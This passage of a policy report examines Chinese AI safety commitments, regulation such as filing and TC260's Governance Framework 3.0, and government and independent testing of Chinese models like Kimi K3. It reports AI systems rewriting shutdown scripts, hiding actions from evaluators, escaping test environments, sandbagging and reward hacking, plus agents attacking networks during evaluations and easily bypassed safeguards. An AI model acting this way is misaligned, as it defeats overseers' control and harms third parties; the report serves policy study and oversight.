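| Secure infrastructure | Results of mock break-ins | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limits and risks | Documentation for each model | D for information sharing | D- for information sharing |
| Study of new risks | Research papers or descriptions of safeguards | Says it filtered the training data of Qwen4-Max | Has described work on reward hacking by agents |

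An F for risk assessment doesn't prove that either company broke its promise on red-teaming. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattacks and self-replication, while the Chinese text prioritizes reliability in ordinary uses. A company could keep its promise by testing its model thoroughly for bad medical advice and still deserve an F.

The evidence on Alibaba is somewhat better than the evidence on DeepSeek. Alibaba has safety teams and a public record of dealing with at least one incident, in which an AI agent acted without permission. The index's reviewers thought it had handled the problem properly. DeepSeek releases its models' weights but is much less open about its safety procedures, so an auditor would have hardly any evidence for deciding whether it kept its promises.

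It is hard to show that either company has broken the Chinese commitments, because they set no date for disclosure and don't specify how much detail is enough. A revision could fix this with little effort by requiring one dated document for each commitment. Even a short document would let outsiders see who is responsible for safety and which tests the company ran.

### The disclosures that CAICT collected

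As a first step in this direction, CAICT began collecting examples from companies in March 2025 and, with AIIA, launched a website that July with brief summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the six undertakings. However, Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and of little help in understanding what individual companies do.

This makes the summaries almost useless for an audit. For example, a reader who learned from a summary that signatories test their models with adversarial prompts before release couldn't tell whether DeepSeek does so, which of its models it tested, or whether it delayed any. The summaries may still help a smaller company learn how others organise their safety work, and perhaps that was their main purpose.

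Concordia AI's account also gives no indication that CAICT inspected the companies or compared their claims with internal records. CAICT wrote the commitments, so it has some reason to present them as a success, and a checker with less at stake would be more credible.

CAICT has relevant technical skills. In July 2025 it tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk, according to ChinAI. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, Concordia AI reports. But these tests examine the model, while the commitments are mostly about the company's conduct. If CAICT quickly breaks through a model's safeguards, it has good reason to ask for the developer's red-teaming report, but the developer of a model that holds up may still not have tested it before release.

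CAICT could combine its tests with the documents it collects and publish a result for each company. So far, most of the test results it reports have been anonymous, according to ChinAI. Anonymity may encourage companies to take part, because they don't risk embarrassment in front of customers and competitors. But a careless company's reputation doesn't suffer, and American developers can't tell which of their Chinese rivals are keeping their promises.

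A foreign group such as the Future of Life Institute can freely criticise companies by name, but it can only assess what those companies choose to disclose. CAICT has better access to Chinese developers but less freedom to criticise them. The most practical arrangement would probably be for CAICT to collect a dated document from each signatory and publish it, so that foreign groups and other outsiders can judge it. Chinese companies would not have to answer to a foreign organisation, but CAICT would have to accept that some of its signatories will look bad.

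### Whether DeepSeek dropped out in 2025

AI Frontiers' claim that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments is probably misleading. Concordia AI and CAICT both give a total of 22 signatories, which is correct only if all 17 original companies, including DeepSeek, stayed.

The Future of Life Institute likewise treats DeepSeek as a continuing signatory. It says the company signed in 2024 and lists the July 2025 text as the version that now applies to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. This is weaker evidence, since the institute may have assumed that the update covered everyone who signed the original.

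Companies were probably not asked to sign again in 2025. CAICT revised the text, added some new names and published the practices it had been collecting. DeepSeek may have contributed nothing to that collection, or may have stayed away from the launch, and either could explain what AI Frontiers wrote. The summaries are too generic for anyone to check. The sources indicate that DeepSeek remained on the list and that being listed reveals very little about its conduct.

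### A Chinese framework that companies could adopt

A Chinese developer that wanted to write a proper safety framework could start from a Chinese one rather than an American one. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is meant as a guideline for any developer of general-purpose models, and it covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing, safeguards, and assigning responsibility.

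The thresholds have two levels. An early warning indicator shows that a model is approaching a serious danger, and a red line marks the limit. The idea goes back to a 2024 proposal by Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, that safety should improve in proportion to capability, with yellow lines as warnings before the red ones. If a model is getting better at biology, for example, the early warning might prompt its developer to run harder tests and strengthen safeguards before the model gets near the red line.

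Besides cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, the thresholds cover persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, and collusion between AI systems, according to Concordia AI. A companion report applied the framework to 18 leading models, looking for signs that they had crossed either level. The laboratory ran evaluations with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers. Using the same software makes Chinese and British tests easier to compare, though it doesn't guarantee the same results.

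No company is known to have adopted the framework. Concordia AI helped write it and had reason to announce any adopters, but named none in its account of the launch. Ten months after the launch, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published frameworks of their own. Companies may be reluctant to adopt the framework because Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, so they would be following a competitor's rules. The framework is also only a guideline, and companies that treat safety as a matter of compliance have little reason to go beyond what the government requires.

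Z.ai has the most to gain from adopting it. The company could adopt the thresholds, changing them as its models require, add a clear rule on when it will withhold a model, and name the person who decides. This would fulfill its overdue Seoul promise with a document of Chinese origin. The laboratory and Concordia AI could make this easier by publishing a short version for companies with only a dozen safety staff.

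### What changed in late 2026

Chinese developers took several steps on safety in the autumn of 2026, but none of the known steps was a company safety framework. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that DeepSeek was working to reduce reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well on a task without doing it properly.

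The staged release is the closest of these to a duty to hold back. A developer that first opens a model to a few users can find problems before everyone has access, which is especially valuable if it plans to publish the weights later. But Z.ai has not published thresholds, so outsiders can't know what would have made it stop between stages.

ByteDance's department is relevant to the Chinese commitment on specialist safety teams, but its value will depend on its powers. It would matter much more if it could delay a Doubao model over a failed test than if it only checked whether the model's answers comply with content rules. An auditor should therefore ask ByteDance who can overrule the head of the department and whether the department has ever delayed a release.

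Moonshot, which had signed neither set of commitments in 2024, limited the cyber capabilities of its new Kimi model that same autumn. Z.ai has signed both but has not yet published the framework it promised. If it releases its next flagship model without one, it will be hard to keep regarding the framework as merely late. Signatures are evidently a weak guide to which Chinese developers will take precautions, and American developers would be unwise to slow down because of signatures alone.

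## What Chinese law and standards already require

A company must pass a government safety check before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the regulator can refuse. China therefore already has the kind of approval process that a safety floor needs. But the check is mainly for politically or socially unacceptable answers. No binding Chinese rule appears to require a developer to test a model for loss of control or for help with weapons, or to hold back a model that fails such tests.

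### Which rules bind

Chinese companies face penalties if they break a law passed by the legislature or a regulation issued by an agency such as the CAC. TC260 writes many of the country's technical standards. A few standards are mandatory and bind like law, while most are only recommended. A recommended standard still becomes hard to avoid when the regulator uses it to decide whether a company may launch its product. Companies can ignore guidance without penalty, including the Governance Framework, China's state-backed document on AI risks and how to reduce them.

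| Rule | Force | What a developer must do, and when | Who checks | Penalty | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Pass a safety assessment and file before offering a public service | Provincial and national offices of the CAC | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service | Content and social stability |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Binding | Keep networks secure at all times; no new duty specific to AI | Mainly the CAC and the police | Fines of up to 10 million yuan | Attacks on networks |
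| Basic security requirements for generative AI | Recommended, but used in filing | Test the training data and the model's answers before filing | The company or an assessor it hires, then the CAC | The service may fail to get its filing | Content, discrimination, personal data |
| Joint policy on agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Get better at detecting, blocking and undoing improper behaviour by agents | Depends on later rules | Depends on later rules | Several, including "operational loss of control" |
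| Emergency-response guideline, September 2025 | Guidance | Sort incidents by type and severity, then respond | The company | None | Security incidents in AI services |
| Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal | The company, third parties and regulators | None | Almost everything, including loss of control |

The Cybersecurity Law has limited relevance to a safety floor. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding an article that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the amendment places no new binding obligations on developers and doesn't directly address dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks. It considers the amendment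 typical of Chinese regulators, who have preferred adding AI provisions to existing laws over passing a separate AI law.

The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. A developer that let thieves into its network might have to pay it. But the offence would be failing to protect the network, and the sum is small for a company the size of Alibaba.

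TC260's emergency-response guideline, published on 22 September 2025, resembles one part of a safety floor, the duty to report incidents. It gives companies a common way to classify AI security incidents and four levels for grading them, but companies don't have to use it. If every developer did, a regulator could compare a report from DeepSeek with one from ByteDance. Separate CAC rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents, generally within four hours. A safety researcher would want to know about both an agent that broke into a company's network and damaged it and a model that deceived its testers without causing damage, but the CAC rules would probably cover only the first.

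### How filing works

Filing is the registration and security assessment that a public generative AI service must pass. It rests on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A company goes through five steps:

1. It works out whether it has to file. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires an assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and in practice this includes general chatbots. A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model can usually go through a shorter registration.
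2. It tests its training data and its model, or hires somebody to do so. TC260 set out the tests in a document of February 2024, which became the basis for a recommended national standard in force since November 2025.
3. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC. The application includes the assessment report, the test questions, a list of blocked keywords and the rules that its staff followed when labelling data. The provincial office reviews these and tries out the service.
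4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews it and may run more tests. If the service passes, the CAC adds it to a public list.
5. After launch, the company has to stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem. Regulators can inspect the service and ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

The tests in the second step use three banks of questions. Under the 2024 document, the first bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. The company tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The second bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The third must have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those,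 so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything to do with China.

The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The 2024 document also asked companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to make malware or biological or chemical weapons. But these dangers are not among the 31, so a company can pass without testing for them.

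The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Most of these are not frontier models, and many are specialised services from companies that will never train one.

Some of the activities that matter most for a safety floor require no filing. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore run experiments on a new model, use it to write the company's own code, or sell it only to foreigners, all without filing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, and a Chinese developer could run the same evaluation on an unreleased model without asking the CAC.

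### Whether filing could include tests for dangerous capabilities

The CAC has shown that it can make companies wait. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the agency finished the Interim Measures, and released several major products after the measures took effect that August, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Standard. This is perhaps the best evidence that China could enforce a duty to hold back releases, since the companies had products ready and faced domestic competitors.

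However, adding a few hundred questions about weapons to the existing question banks would not be enough. A chatbot can pass the ordinary test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable when the answers are rude or inaccurate, but one complete set of instructions for making a dangerous virus could be too many. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore try to find the most a model can do for a skilled and persistent user, which is hard to infer from the share of questions it answers badly. They also need to know what it can do after somebody removes its safeguards, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

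A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists this among its examples of unexpected behaviour, citing industry reports of models that deliberately performed worse once they discovered they were being evaluated. A fixed question bank assembled by the company itself is a poor way to detect this behaviour.

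In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that compliance testing still needed work. He wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines self-assessment by companies, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Filing could work this way for dangerous capabilities. The developer would run the tests, an independent laboratory would repeat the most important ones, and the CAC would decide whether to allow the launch.

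The hardest problem is timing, because a model reaches the CAC when its developer is ready to sell it, perhaps months after training ended. By then the developer's own staff may have been using it every day. The model could have copied itself or attacked another company's computers before the developer applied.

Reform would therefore have two parts, the first much easier than the second. Without any new law, TC260 could add dangerous-capability tests to the filing standard and apply them only to the most capable models, so that small companies didn't have to pay for them. These tests would cover only releases, because the Interim Measures exempt internal use from filing and a standard can't change that. Extending filing to internal use would take a new regulation, with a trigger based on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

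### How quickly binding rules can come

Beijing can regulate AI quickly when it wants to. The CAC published draft rules in late December 2025 on human-like AI services, which imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with their users. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months later. The Interim Measures took about four months to go from a draft in April 2023 to binding rules in August.

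Under the draft on human-like services, companies would have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Services with a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly active users, would need a safety assessment. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the rules approached. Two of the largest Chinese developers were thus willing to withdraw a product feature because of a rule that was only a few months old.

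Rules on dangerous capabilities would probably take longer. Emotional dependence and harm to children are close to the CAC's usual concern with social stability, and a company can easily count its users. Measuring whether a model would resist shutdown is much harder, and experts still disagree about how to do it. But the seven-month timetable makes it difficult to argue that Chinese lawmaking is too slow to produce a safety floor.

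Rules on agents are further along. Under the joint policy of May 2026, developers should improve their ability to discover, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to The Standard, China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world. A mandatory standard could turn some of the policy's broad aims into specific requirements that companies must meet. If it covers only permissions and record-keeping, however, it would help customers but do little about an agent that escapes during development.

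### The Governance Framework from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has published a new version of the Governance Framework every September since 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. Each version emphasizes severe risks more than the one before.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. It also warned that AI could give malicious people knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and help attackers automate cyberattacks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration because it consists largely of goals and principles.

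In version 1.0, TC260 also made a more practical proposal that has received less attention. It suggested registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached a certain threshold, and requiring safety protections for them from design onwards. This is almost exactly what filing lacks, because the system's capability would trigger the duties, which would begin before release. TC260 didn't specify the threshold, and the CAC has not turned the proposal into a rule.

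Version 2.0, from September 2025, went further on both weapons and loss of control. It warned that terrorists might learn about weapons through AI systems that retrieve information, and advised developers to exclude sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. For loss of control, it recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor who considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

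In version 2.0, TC260 also began grading risks by how intelligent the system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. The last factor could be a problem for a safety floor, because an unreleased model that only 50 engineers can use would rate low on it even if it were the most capable model in the country. A regulator who based binding rules on these grades would have to make sure that high capability alone could put a model in the top grade.

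TC260 published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the notice on Xinhua's website, TC260 worked with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. Version 3.0 describes loss of control that had already occurred, including models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid what they had done from evaluators, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads.

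Cyberattacks now have their own category. One entry covers criminals who can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. Another covers agents that start with a legitimate task, then decide to attack a computer system and do so without being asked. A safeguard that only blocks malicious requests would miss the second kind of attack.

The drafters also list the theft of model weights among the risks to computing infrastructure, a risk the companies' own Chinese commitments don't mention. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes version 3.0 as covering all the disaster risks in the American debate, including biological weapons, along with many others. It reports that risks now have five grades and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow. An appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and only the permissions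 it needs, with human approval for dangerous operations. It also recommends that companies cancel a retired agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running.

These precautions are useful, and an engineer could carry them out. But the framework is not binding, so a developer doesn't have to stop even at the highest of the five grades. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, explains that regulators may still use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise products. A company that ignored the document completely would therefore be taking a risk.

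The framework's main influence is on later standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States would with its comparable AI Risk Management Framework. The labelling standards support this prediction, but labelling is easier than testing for dangerous capabilities and closer to the CAC's long-standing interest in content.

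### Draft AI laws

China has no general AI law, though scholars have been drafting one for years. The most relevant proposal for a safety floor is the Model AI Law, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences first published in August 2023 and has since revised. It would create a "negative list" of AI that needs special control. A company would need a government permit to develop or provide anything on the list, but filing would be enough for other systems.

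If the government put frontier models on that list, the permit would solve the timing problem, because regulators could set conditions before training began, such as thresholds, secure storage for the weights and tests before internal use. But the team designed the list to keep regulation narrow as well as to control dangerous systems. The government would decide what went on it, and if it listed only deepfakes and facial recognition, the permit would not help establish a frontier safety floor.

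New expert drafts, which have no legal force, appeared in the autumn of 2026, and Concordia AI covered them in the October issue of *AI Safety in China*. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' version of the Reuters report. Such research can take a long time. The first real sign of progress would be an official draft with a duty that applies before a model is released.

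### Whether Beijing would use these powers for a floor

The filing system and recent official statements give some grounds for optimism. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech identifies this as his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside, The Standard reports. Two weeks later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). If the leadership wanted a floor, the CAC could begin by refusing to approve any frontier model that lacked a satisfactory test report.

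On a pessimistic reading, Beijing will keep using its powers mostly to control information and promote AI. Sheehan and Singer say that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect it to stay prominent. Graylin and colleagues found in July 2026 that regulators were still focused on content and information security. *AI Safety in China* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that very advanced AI could escape control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

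Version 3.0 gives the pessimists some support. In its opening principles, it calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", though it also commits to studying common rules for catastrophic risks. It lists foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk, so an American negotiator who proposed a floor that addressed "the risks in your own framework" would be referring to a list that includes American policy.

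Chinese state media also distrust American calls for restraint. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI argued in September for moderating the pace of frontier development, a China Daily editorial called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's version of the Reuters report. It also complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". That is an objection to being left out, and it could be compatible with joining on equal terms. But a rule requiring Chinese developers to stop would be hard to defend in China if it looked like an American idea.

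The optimists are probably right about what the CAC could do, at least for public releases, but the pessimists are probably right about what it has done so far. Most of the evidence for the pessimistic reading predates the warnings from Xi and Wang, so priorities may be changing. However, DigiChina's contributors doubted that Xi's speech showed concern about misaligned models in the sense safety researchers mean. Wang's warning is better evidence because it is more specific and comes from the agency that would have to act. Still, as far as outsiders know, the CAC has not yet refused a launch on these grounds.

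The mandatory standard on agents should help settle the matter. If it requires developers to test for escape and deception, and to keep agents that fail off real networks even inside the company, China's own rules will contain an important part of a safety floor. If it covers only agents already on sale, or lets developers pass by having an emergency plan, Chinese law will still not cover accidents like the one in July 2026. American developers would then have little reason to treat Chinese regulation as a substitute for the promises that Chinese companies have not made.

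## Testing Chinese models and deciding whether to release their weights

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open Chinese model without its developer's consent. British and American government testers have found that several Chinese models trail the best American models by months in cyber skills and have weak safeguards. But outside testers can't see what a developer does before release. The decision to publish the weights matters more than any later test, because once they are public, nobody can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

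### What outsiders can test

An outside tester who downloads a model's weights can run it on private computers as often as necessary without the developer knowing. The tester can also disable the model's safeguards to find out the most it can do, which is important because a criminal could do the same. Some safety research is possible only with the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the work of AISI's Model Transparency team as an example. With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, a tester has to send every request to the developer's servers, and the developer can watch the test, change the model or block the account.

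Outsiders can learn much less from the weights about how the developer made the model. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay stresses that an open-weight model isn't the same as an open-source one, because the developer may keep the data and development history secret. An outsider usually can't tell whether the model did anything dangerous during training, what the developer's tests found, or how the staff used the model before release.

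Outside testers also can't see the developer's next model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only extended the post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a base model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Yet Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the new model was close to American ones at hacking. Testers who examined GLM-5.2 in June could not have measured that improvement until Z.ai let people use GLM-5.3 in August.

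### Concordia AI's risk index

The broadest set of test results comes from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first study, in November 2025, covered 50 models from 15 developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. The risk areas were cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

In each area, a model receives a capability score for skills that could contribute to harm, such as exploiting flaws in software, and a safety score for how well it behaves, for example by refusing harmful requests. Concordia AI combines the two into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. If two models score equally on knowledge of dangerous viruses, but one refuses nine out of ten harmful requests and the other refuses two, the model that refuses two gets the higher index. A model with almost no knowledge of viruses could get a low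 index even if it never refused a harmful request.

Over the previous year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then less risky in the first three areas, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply for biological risks. The index stayed low throughout for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. GPT and Claude were also the only model families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 ways to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.

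Many of the safeguards against biological misuse were poor. On one test, only 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than half.

The evidence on loss of control is more indirect. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. These results are worrying, but a model's honesty score may not predict whether it would resist shutdown.

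AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, summarised the report for the first quarter of 2026 as showing better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. Companies thus seem to be improving on the risks that customers and regulators already ask about. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. Changes to the platform could explain some of that rise, so comparing models within one version is safer than comparing them across the two.

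The index is particularly weak for open models because it counts refusals in a model's favour, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. For an open model, the capability score is the better guide to the worst that could happen.

Shanghai AI Laboratory runs a separate series of tests based on its own risk framework, with more focus on loss of control. Its latest report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also examined agents interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that contact with other agents may not make them less safe. So China has testers who can look for signs of loss of control, even if its developers show less interest in it.

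### British and American government tests

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on two kinds of cyber task. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

The second kind of test was longer. In a simulation called The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it was new.

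Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they easily got round its refusals. The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the Claude models.

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI found that the model was the most capable from China when it came out in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

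The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had launched this 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, with an update in August. It has two main results:

- On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models managed it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
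- On The Last Ones, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody instructs it to and gives it initial access. They noted that the simulated network has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. A bank's network would be much harder to attack.

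For the comparison, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets the versions with the safeguards on. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The joint assessment covered only cyber risks, and the testers ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. Suitable tests exist for other dangers. For example, a future assessment of a Chinese model could usefully include AISI's RepliBench benchmark, which measures the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. In late 2025, the best models were fairly good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up lasting copies.

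### CAICT's tests

CAICT's tests are closer to product certification. Its July 2025 round examined the security of 15 models' coding abilities. ChinAI reports that two models were rated high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable risk", the safest category.

CAICT has also found failures in models that reason at length before they answer. One Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to provoke it. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive material in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning, which a check of the final answers alone could miss.

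In 2026, companies could register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. This is better than anonymous scores, but a company that expects a bad result doesn't have to register. A certificate for secure code would also reveal little about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute in Beijing, has said that Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

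### Whether Kimi K3 met a minimal floor

Kimi K3 is a good test case because two governments examined it before its weights came out. The table compares the public evidence with the six parts of a minimal floor.

| Part of the floor | Public evidence on Kimi K3 | Does it show that K3 met the floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control | Two governments tested its cyber skills after launch; their assessment didn't cover biology, chemistry or loss of control | Only for cyber, and only thanks to outsiders |
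| Written thresholds | Moonshot signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Chinese ones in 2024, so it had not promised to set any | No |
| Duty to hold back | Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned | No |
| Security of weights | The weights stayed private for 11 days after launch; how well Moonshot guarded them is unknown | No |
| Monitoring of internal use | Outsiders can't observe this | No |
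| Incident reports | Chinese rules require reports of serious cybersecurity incidents, but these don't go to the other side | No |

A "no" means the evidence is missing, and Moonshot may have taken precautions that outsiders can't see. It could have tested whether K3 could help someone build biological weapons and found nothing alarming. But an American developer deciding whether to delay its own model can't rely on a test without evidence that it happened.

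The third row is the most revealing because Moonshot uploaded the weights four days after the joint assessment was published, so it had time to read the assessment first.

That decision may have been reasonable. K3 was well behind the leading closed models, and anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so the added danger was only what K3 could do beyond GLM-5.2. K3 got six steps further into the simulated attack on average, which is a real difference but perhaps not enough to justify withholding it. Moonshot's case would be much stronger if it had said in advance what result would have made it wait. Its later decision to remove cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training suggests that it came to see a problem, although competitors and regulators can't check what threshold it now uses.

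### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights are files that anyone can copy. If Moonshot deleted K3 from its website, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it and pass it on. Moonshot couldn't see who they are, switch off their copies or force them to update.

Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are released. A company that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns and ban users, but it can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's computer. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but AISI warns that these are often easy to reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard tests may miss the damage.

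Licences are not much help either. A developer can forbid military or criminal use, but it would have to discover any breach and enforce the licence, possibly in another country. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

The most durable precaution is probably to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Alibaba and Moonshot say they have begun to do for some risks. A criminal then has to teach the model something new, which takes more data and skill than removing its refusals. This works less well for hacking than for biological weapons, because a model that is very good at writing software has already learned much of what hacking requires.

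### Four ways to release a model

**Full release** means publishing the weights at launch or soon afterwards, as Moonshot did with K3. Anyone can then get the model, and the developer can no longer correct a mistake.

In a **staged release**, a developer lets people use a model for some time before publishing its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and delayed publishing its weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Axios reports that the model had found vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs so that maintainers could fix them. It has since published the weights.

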